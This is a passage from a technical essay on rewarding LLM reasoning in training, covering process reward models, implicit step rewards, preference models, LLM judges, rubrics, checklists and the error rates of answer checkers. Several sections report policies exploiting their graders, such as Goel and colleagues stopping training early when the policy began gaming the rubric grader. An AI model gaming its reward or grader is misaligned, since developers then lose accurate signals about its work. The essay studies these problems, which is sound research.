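The grader trained on human labels was the best at finding errors overall, despite having the smallest dataset. The Monte Carlo grader beat it on the easy GSM8K questions, 74.0 to 68.2, but lost on Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3. This is roughly what one would expect if Monte Carlo labels count a step as valid because it leads to the right answer, since right-answer solutions to hard problems more often contain wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K questions and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH questions.

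Best-of-8 selection appears to favour the Monte Carlo labels, but I wouldn't put much weight on gaps of about a point, and none of the four graders beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 is also a poor test of step grading because it checks only the final answer. A grader that rightly marks down a solution for reaching the correct answer through faulty reasoning may then choose one with cleaner reasoning but a wrong answer, which counts as a failure.

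The difference is clearer on flawed positives. On the 259 from Omni-MATH in ProcessBench, the grader trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data located the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on human labels in 28.2%. To do better, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting grader was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on a larger dataset filtered in this way located the error in 56.0% of those flawed positives and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench overall.

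That grader has held up fairly well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a method that beats it on the MATH part of ProcessBench but not overall, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this test. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) still uses Monte Carlo labels, with eight continuations per step, as a baseline.

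### Step rewards without step labels

A third approach gets step scores from a model that has only ever seen whole-solution labels. It starts with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\phi$, learns from solutions marked right or wrong. The reward for step $s_t$, given the question $x$ and the earlier steps, is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})},$$

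where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. With $\beta = 1$, a step that the trained copy finds twice as likely as the reference does earns about +0.69, and one it finds half as likely earns −0.69. Training fits the sum of these rewards to the label on the whole solution. The steps share out the credit between them without anyone having labelled one, which is why researchers call the rewards implicit.

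*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such graders on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. The graders beat a reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* at best-of-N selection on MATH, and adding step-level data did not improve them further. Cui and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in a training method called PRIME. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), PRIME keeps updating the reward model during training, using only outcome labels for the policy's latest solutions. This partly answers DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, because each new label requires only an answer check. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only where outcomes are either right or wrong. Its own method trains on comparisons between whole attempts instead.

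Implicit rewards are easy to obtain because they contain no new information about whether a step is valid. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), which applies them to translation, derives the step reward as the change in the expected outcome from one step to the next, so digit-cancelling should earn a positive reward if it tends to end in right answers. The Qwen team's results are consistent with this concern. Two implicit graders from Cui and colleagues scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, level with *Math-Shepherd*'s own grader at 31.5. They also came last in best-of-8 selection, which conflicts with the earlier results on MATH. The Qwen team multiplied the step scores together, which may have put these graders at a disadvantage. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that offers another explanation, which is that token-level implicit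 rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly.

### Turning step scores into one reward

Suppose a grader gives the four steps of a solution 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. To compare this solution with others, developers need a single number, and they have several ways to get one.

Multiplying the scores gives 0.23. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. The product also penalises longer solutions. Five steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36, so training on the product rewards a policy for writing fewer steps or combining several into one.

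Taking the minimum of the step scores gives 0.3. Length no longer matters in itself, and the policy can raise its reward only by improving its weakest step. The choice between product and minimum made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, who got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

Taking the last score gives 0.9 and ignores the doubt about the third step. That would be unreasonable for a grader trained on human labels, but it makes sense for one trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score predicts the same event, a correct final answer, and the last prediction uses the most information. Multiplying the predictions counts the same doubt repeatedly. Three predictions of 0.5 would give 0.125, even though the chance of success is still one half. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the last score worked best for Monte Carlo graders, while the product and minimum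 worked better for graders trained on human or LLM labels. But the last score alone only estimates whether the final answer is right, even though the grader has scored every step.

Reinforcement learning often adds up the rewards from each step onwards. The sum here is 3.05, and an empty extra step that scored 0.9 would raise it to 3.95. A method called PURE avoids this by setting a response's value by its worst step. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PURE does this because sums amplify a grader's errors and let the policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

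### DeepSeek's objections and program-checked steps

DeepSeek's two objections to neural reward models, that models can exploit them and that retraining them takes extra resources, also applied to step graders. *VeriGate* warns against relying on PRM scores as the main reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at selecting solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

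Developers face two further difficulties before training starts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the usual training methods depend on precise step labels, which remain hard to get. Developers must also decide what counts as a step. The ProcessBench team found that some models broke their solutions into fragments while others combined several deductions in one step, so the team used a language model to redivide every solution before the annotators saw it.

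Some researchers reply that a step grader needn't be a learned model. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Sudoku and Minesweeper. In these games each step is a move, and a conventional program can find good moves from any position. In Sokoban, for example, the program searches for the shortest solutions. A move that begins one of them earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1. At each position the model generates four moves, training compares their scores, and play continues from one of the best.

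| Training reward | Sokoban solved, % | Sudoku solved, % | Minesweeper solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Final result only (GRPO) | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Monte Carlo step values (VinePPO) | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Program-checked moves | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

The Monte Carlo method probably failed because the starting model almost never won. If every continuation loses, good and bad moves both score 0. A program that can already play doesn't have this problem. However, some of the gain may come from the procedure and not the reward, since continuing from the best of four moves gives the policy more promising positions. The researchers also didn't match total computation across methods.

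Some of the benefit transferred to other tasks. Training on mathematics and the games, with a program checking the moves, gave an average of 52.8% on seven general reasoning benchmarks. The average was 51.3% when the games rewarded only winning, and 49.3% with mathematics alone.

This answers DeepSeek's worry about exploitation well, because the policy has no learned grader to fool. It supports the argument about locating errors much more than the argument about valid reasoning. The program checks only the move, so a policy that picks the right square for a nonsensical reason still earns +1. The scores also depend on the program's own strategy. In Sudoku, a correct digit earns 0 if the program would have filled a different cell first. In Sokoban, a legal push that permanently traps a box earns the same 0 as a harmless detour.

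*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step in tasks built from predefined operations. The program compares the step with the operation's declared type, meaning the kinds of input and output the operation allows. This check needs no step labels, but a step can have the right type and still be the wrong step to take.

Ordinary written mathematics has no list of legal moves and no solver that can determine which sentence should come next. Yuan and colleagues faced the same problem with general tool use, so they had an expert language model supply the reference actions. On held-out tasks, this too beat rewarding only the final result, but the step rewards are only as reliable as the expert model's judgement.

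## The case for trained judges

Yuan and colleagues relied on an expert model's judgement because no program could list the right moves. Supporters of trained judges argue that programs can't list the right answers for most valuable reasoning either. Business analysis, medical advice and explanations of difficult ideas have no answer key. But people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have specified in advance, and their verdicts can supply a reward.

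The real test of a research plan, for example, is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive and in medicine also raises ethical problems, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. But an experienced supervisor can find flaws in a student's plan before anyone runs an experiment.

The idea is older than today's language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip but had no obvious way to write a reward function for it. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The robot learned to do the backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

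### Scores from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier in some tasks than giving a score. Training still needs a score, so a preference model learns one that would explain the choices. If it gives responses $a$ and $b$ the scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

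This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose a preference model gives solution A, which simplified 16/64 correctly, a score of 1.2, and solution C, which ended with 0.25, a score of 0.2. The difference of 1 means the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks C, so unexpected choices change the scores more. With enough comparisons, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted share of raters who prefer A matches the actual share.

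The judge's prediction depends only on the difference between the two solutions' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction as any other pair with that difference, so no particular score means "correct", and one wrong solution can score well above another.

### Where correctness comes in

The formula contains no term for truth. Correctness affects the scores only as far as raters notice it and prize it. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $a$, the best-fitting gap is

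$$r_a - r_b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

D worked out 64 ÷ 16 as 5 and answered 1/5, but its layout is neater than A's. If 60% of raters check the division and choose A, while the rest choose D for its layout, the preference model scores A 0.41 higher. If only 30% check, the model scores D 0.85 higher, even though it has fitted its data perfectly. More comparisons from the same raters wouldn't correct this ranking.

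Mistakes in a research plan are harder to spot than mistakes in an exercise like 16/64, which doesn't need raters, so the problem is likely to be worse on the tasks that most need judges. Pan and colleagues argue that preference training suits broad qualities such as helpfulness but not the strict demands of reasoning.

Better raters would produce better scores, but careful rating is difficult. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human raters' verdicts on complex tasks failed to hold about 33% of the time when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

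### Judges that write an assessment first

An LLM judge, unlike a preference model, can redo a calculation or write its own answer for comparison before it decides. A judge that divides 64 by 16 itself should catch D's mistake even if the layout is neat.

Developers can use verifiable rewards to train a judge to choose between two responses, provided they already know which is better. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 such pairs. For 5,000 mathematics questions, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests taken from real conversations with chatbots, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, so its response fit the original poorly. They then trained the judge as the policy, using GRPO. The judge wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and an outcome verifier rewarded it when the verdict was right.

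The Meta researchers tested the judge on pairs that people had compared and on pairs with a known correct answer. The table shows its accuracy and that of the strongest preference model in their comparison.

| Grader | Agrees with human preference, % | Picks the correct response, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| The same model after J1 training | 66.3 | 72.9 |
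| DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter preference model | 68.3 | 66.7 |

Training made the judge much better at identifying correct responses but hardly changed how well it predicted people's preferences. Identifying correct responses is the more useful skill for grading reasoning. But the judge improved on questions with known answers, so the result is weaker evidence that it can assess advice or analysis.

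The trained judge also remained sensitive to the order of the two responses. Swapping them changed its verdict on 21.9% of the pairs with known answers. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter version only when it was right in both orders reduced these reversals from 36.8% to 28.7%.

### Splitting a verdict into criteria

An overall verdict leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric settles much of that in advance by listing criteria for a particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a policy with GRPO. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

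$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria. The two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose, each have a weight of 1. Three important criteria have weights of 0.7 each, one optional criterion has 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall has 0.9, for a total of 5.3.

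A response that applied the formula correctly to the patient's data but recommended all 780 would meet at least one essential and one important criterion, so it would earn at least 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, for dangerous advice. Checking only the recommended dose would have given it 0. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This may help because the judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, though the developer then has less control over the weights.

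One study compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical advice with criteria written by doctors. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What the judge had when it scored a response | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0 |
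| A rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The rubric generated without a reference answer is the most relevant to tasks with no answer key, and it raised the score by eight points over unaided judging. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Multiple-choice science questions provide a more independent check, and on these rubric training beat unaided judging by up to 7% in relative terms.

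Narrower questions should also make judges more consistent. Feng and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Asking judges to write their own rubric first reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), three newer judges reached the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria, although judges that agree may share a mistake. *RAR^2* (2026) keeps only criteria that distinguish between responses and on which the judge's verdict is stable. Its results improved on those of Gunjal and colleagues' method by an average of 3.09% for a smaller policy and 3.66% for a larger one.

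Rubrics can help even when an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps an answer checker would miss.

#### Research plans put before experts

The best human evidence for rubrics comes from Goel and colleagues' work on research plans. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The policy received only the goal, while the grader, a frozen copy of the same model from before training, also received the criteria. Any improvement therefore came from the extra information in the rubric rather than from a more capable grader.

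The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal. Overall, the experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments. They also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan.

The trained model's plans were not better in every way. Experts preferred them for feasibility only 36.4% of the time and found them slightly less clear to carry out. A panel of stronger language models agreed only modestly with the experts on individual cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So the rubric scores were noisy for individual plans but useful on average. Goel and colleagues stopped training early because the policy had begun to exploit the grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026)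 reports the same problem for ordinary LLM judges.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound assessment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human-written critiques of the same responses. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Some of the flawed critiques were false, while others raised a trivial point and missed the main fault. Correct verdicts with flawed critiques are the judge's version of flawed positives, and a method that rewards only the verdict, like J1's, reinforces them.

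Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a measure of this problem and a way to reduce it. They began with pairs of responses for which expert annotators had explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped the vague ones. Each judge had to list five reasons before its verdict, and another language model matched them with the human reasons. No reason could count twice, so a judge couldn't score well with one sweeping remark. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human reasons that the judge found:

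$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the total score of the judge's matches.

In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that response A exceeded the limit and didn't mention the product. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found three of the four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but found none of them. It accepted the claim in B's heading that the adverts were under 100 characters, and praised the emoji. A test that scored only the verdicts would rate the two judges equally.

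The same difference appeared across the whole test. The two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a judge gets no credit for a real fault that the annotators overlooked. (The paper calls right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that more often describes a model that hides its aims during training. These results are not evidence of that.)

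#### Rewarding the reasons as well

The training experiment is stronger evidence, because it compares judges that differ only in their reward. One version earned a reward for the right verdict. For the other, the researchers multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The score for reasons is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them early. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first two match, it gets (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If its first and third match, it gets (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. This score is multiplied by the score for the verdict, so the judge gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or none of its reasons match. Rewarding reasons alone had failed because the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

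| Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general test | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it, % | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

The two versions received almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, but the first became worse at explaining its verdicts. It had learned to choose well without checking carefully, much as a policy can learn to reach right answers by bad methods.

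Better reasons also led to better verdicts on new material. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the larger judge's accuracy was 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward. When the researchers used each judge to train a policy, the combined reward raised the policy's creative-writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. On difficult general prompts, the score rose only from 19.1% to 21.2%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

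The main drawback of this remedy is that people have to write out their reasons, and language models are not yet a good substitute. In a small test on 49 critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro told sound critiques from flawed ones 73% of the time unaided, and 92% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique. The paper's solution is to collect human critiques for part of the data and train a second model to predict the scores for the rest.

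### A less accurate grader that trained a better policy

Verdict accuracy may be a poor guide to a judge's value in training as well as to its reasoning. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They collected 130,000 instructions from real users and had a language model write a checklist for each one, based on how sample responses could fail. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored responses against each item, with help from a program where code could check the item exactly. The researchers used the scores to choose the better of two responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to favour it.

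The baselines for the checklist method were two well-known preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The RewardBench column shows how often each grader picks the better response, and the other columns show how well the trained policies performed.

| Grader | RewardBench, reasoning | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
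|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 98.1 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 97.3 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | – | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 88.5 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The judge with a checklist was nearly ten points less accurate than Skywork on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but it was the only grader whose policy improved on all five tests. The judge's size doesn't explain the improvement, because the same judge without a checklist made the policy worse on all five. When a user asked for a short Spanish translation, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct answer and gibberish. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork had the opposite problem on another request, scoring two acceptable sentences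 containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0.

The advantage over preference models is narrower than the paper's title suggests. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets specific requirements, which is what a checklist rewards. On the two tests of general requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, training with Skywork produced the better policy. But the RewardBench comparison understates the judge's accuracy, because the researchers generated the checklists for it without sample responses. The policies were trained to follow instructions, so the study doesn't show that checklists would work equally well for long chains of reasoning.

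## How often graders disagree about the same solution

An answer checker, a step grader and a preference model could each mark the invented solutions A to D differently. To measure how often that happens in practice, researchers collect real solutions, label which are correct, and compare graders' verdicts with those labels. No policy trains on the verdicts, so the tests mostly count mistakes that a grader makes when no model is learning to exploit it. Most tests treat any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if its working is nonsensical, as in B.

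### Right answers that checkers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three answer-checking programs that developers often use in training. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the answer key, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

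The researchers then ran the checkers on responses from the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. On mathematics, all three checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher, meaning that almost all the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower.

| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics sets, % | Recall, Skywork-OR1 (one of the four), % | Recall, general science, % |
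|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 86 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 92 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 93 | 88 | 47 |

On a question asking for an angle, the answer key gave π/4, the model answered 45°, and the checker rejected it. Another key used $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$. The model had written the same quantity as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, and a program can match the two only if its programmers wrote in support for the $C_n^4$ notation. Answers in general science, which here includes physics and finance, vary even more in form.

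*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined responses rejected by another checker, Prime Verifier. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems, and Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that were in the required format. Two language models marked these again, and both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%). The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one that was wrong. Ordinary language in the response or the answer key caused the most false rejections, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

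The abstract of *TinyV* says this problem affects over 38% of the model's responses, but 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were actually correct. The model wrote about a million responses, so the checker accepted at most about 770,000. If all of those were correct, the checker rejected about 10% of the correct responses, which is close to Huang and colleagues' results. The two percentages differ so much because most responses were correct, so wrongly rejecting even a modest share of them accounted for many of the rejections.

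Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without needing labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced, so any rejection is a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, even though Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle.

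The two least tolerant configurations were both settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The program could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added.

Xin's rewrites contain stray punctuation more often than real responses do, so these figures probably overstate how many correct answers a checker rejects in practice. They are better evidence that accuracy scores from two papers may not be comparable if the papers used different checker settings, which authors seldom report.

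One of the four configurations also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed numbers to differ from the key by 0.01%. In Xin's test, it therefore accepted every answer that was off by one if the key was 10,000 or larger, and none if the key was smaller. This tolerance might suit a physical measurement, but it is a mistake in a counting problem.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

An LLM judge can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but this flexibility also lets it accept answers that aren't equivalent. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured how often a rule-based checker and an LLM judge wrongly accepted or rejected answers on MATH-500. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while the judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2%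 false negatives.

The table applies these rates to 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions. It also includes AceMath-7B-RM, a math reward model that *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) evaluated on different data.

| Grader | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| LLM judge | 84 | 16 | 34 | 66 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 61 | 39 | 2 | 98 |

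If the checker and the judge graded the same solutions, they must have disagreed on about 34 of the 100 wrong ones. They would disagree on about 6 of the correct ones if the judge rejected everything the checker did, and on about 27 if they never rejected the same solution. In total, they would give different verdicts on between 39 and 60 of the 200 solutions.

Learned graders can be too strict as well as too lenient. AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. These rates depend on the score the researchers chose as the cut-off for acceptance, and a lower cut-off would have rejected fewer correct responses but accepted more wrong ones. The researchers also made the wrong responses by corrupting answers, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

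#### Why precision can hide false positives

Judges look much better in Huang and colleagues' tests, where even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a precision of 0.95 to 0.99 on the four mathematics sets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the false positive rate that Cai and colleagues found, because precision also depends on how many of the solutions are correct.

If the judge grades 900 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones, it accepts about 754 of the correct ones and 34 of the wrong ones, for a precision of 0.96. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the same error rates give a precision of only 0.71.

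Huang and colleagues also tested the small Qwen judge only on responses that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, most of which were wrong. Its precision fell to between 0.57 and 0.80. The higher share of wrong responses may not explain the whole drop, because these responses were probably also harder to mark. Developers who use a judge to recover correct answers that a checker has rejected can expect precision closer to this lower range.

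A judge that has the answer key can still accept a response that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues replaced the responses to 471 questions with empty symbols, such as a single opening brace. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, accepted 29.7% of them. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%, and xVerify-0.5B, a much smaller model trained to give a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted 0.2%. The smallest model therefore did about as well as the largest. Ordinary test sets contain few such responses, so a judge's accuracy on those sets is a poor measure of this weakness.

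#### Disputed answers and newer judges

In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cases that are hardest for judges. They started with more than 1.3 million responses and removed those on which three smaller Qwen models agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 reached the same verdict under several different prompts. People labelled the remaining responses, most of which went into a test called VerifierBench.

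| Judge | Mathematics, accuracy % | Average of four subject areas, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 79.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1 | 90.8 |

These aren't typical error rates, since the researchers had removed the easy cases. Their own judge, CompassVerifier, also had an advantage because it was trained on different examples from the same collection. On the hard part of VerifyBench, another group's test, CompassVerifier's lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrank from about 12 points to 8. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on VerifyBench's hard items, while the best systems lose about 8.

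The judges made mistakes in both directions. They tended to accept any mathematically equivalent expression, even when the question asked for a simplification. On the toy question, that would mean accepting 2/8 as a simplified form of 16/64. They also had trouble when the key listed several acceptable answers and a response gave only one of them. Most of the disputed answers were wrong, which Gupta and Joshi take as a sign that judges accept too much. But Liu and colleagues had balanced the test set, so this is weak evidence.

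Newer judges do much better when they have the answer key. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Their average accuracy was 96.5%.

However, the correct labels came partly from the judges themselves. The researchers combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 versions of the judge. When at least 90% of these agreed on an answer, their verdict became the label, and people labelled only the other 47 answers. All 60 versions agreed on 429 answers, so any mistake they shared on those was counted as correct. The average judge's roughly 21 measured errors were therefore all among the remaining 171 answers, an error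 rate of about 12% on those.

Judges with similar accuracy could err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points. The exact figures are uncertain because each judge made so few errors, but a developer can evidently make a judge stricter without making it noticeably more accurate.

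### What a score responds to without the answer key

A grader without an answer key has to judge the answer from the question and the working. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much such graders use each. They took solutions to mathematics problems, altered part of what the grader saw, and measured how much its score changed. The graders included PRMs from two open families, and the researchers used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

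Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing a solution with the wrong question had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had the largest, especially on GSM8K. Reducing a solution to its final answer also changed the scores a great deal.

The researchers then used altered inputs to choose among 16 solutions to each problem. The solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which averaged 64.4% on four test sets without any selection.

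| What the grader saw | Accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter grader, % | Accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter grader, % |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Solution paired with the wrong question | 65.4 | 64.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that earlier work has overstated how much these models understand the problem. The result with the question removed is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so the grader can often reconstruct what it needs. All 16 candidates also answer the same question, and if the generator rarely misreads it, seeing the question does little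 to help the grader tell good candidates from bad ones.

In the more revealing wrong-question test, the solution is perfect but answers a different problem, so it is wrong. A grader that checked whether a solution answered the question should have lowered its score at least as much here as when only the numbers changed. The actual grader seems to react strongly when the numbers in the question and solution conflict, but less when the whole problem is different. This supports the researchers' view that the scores track consistency.

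Such a grader would probably miss a common kind of error, misreading the question. If a policy misread 16/64 as 16/48 and correctly simplified it to 1/3, the working would be coherent throughout. The grader could catch the mistake only by comparing the working with the original question, and the difference might be a single digit.

Graders without an answer key can also reject correct solutions because they can't solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou, Xu and colleagues in which such a grader rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An average error rate would hide this difference, and developers most need a grader's help on the hard problems.

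### When judges make the same mistakes

One natural remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

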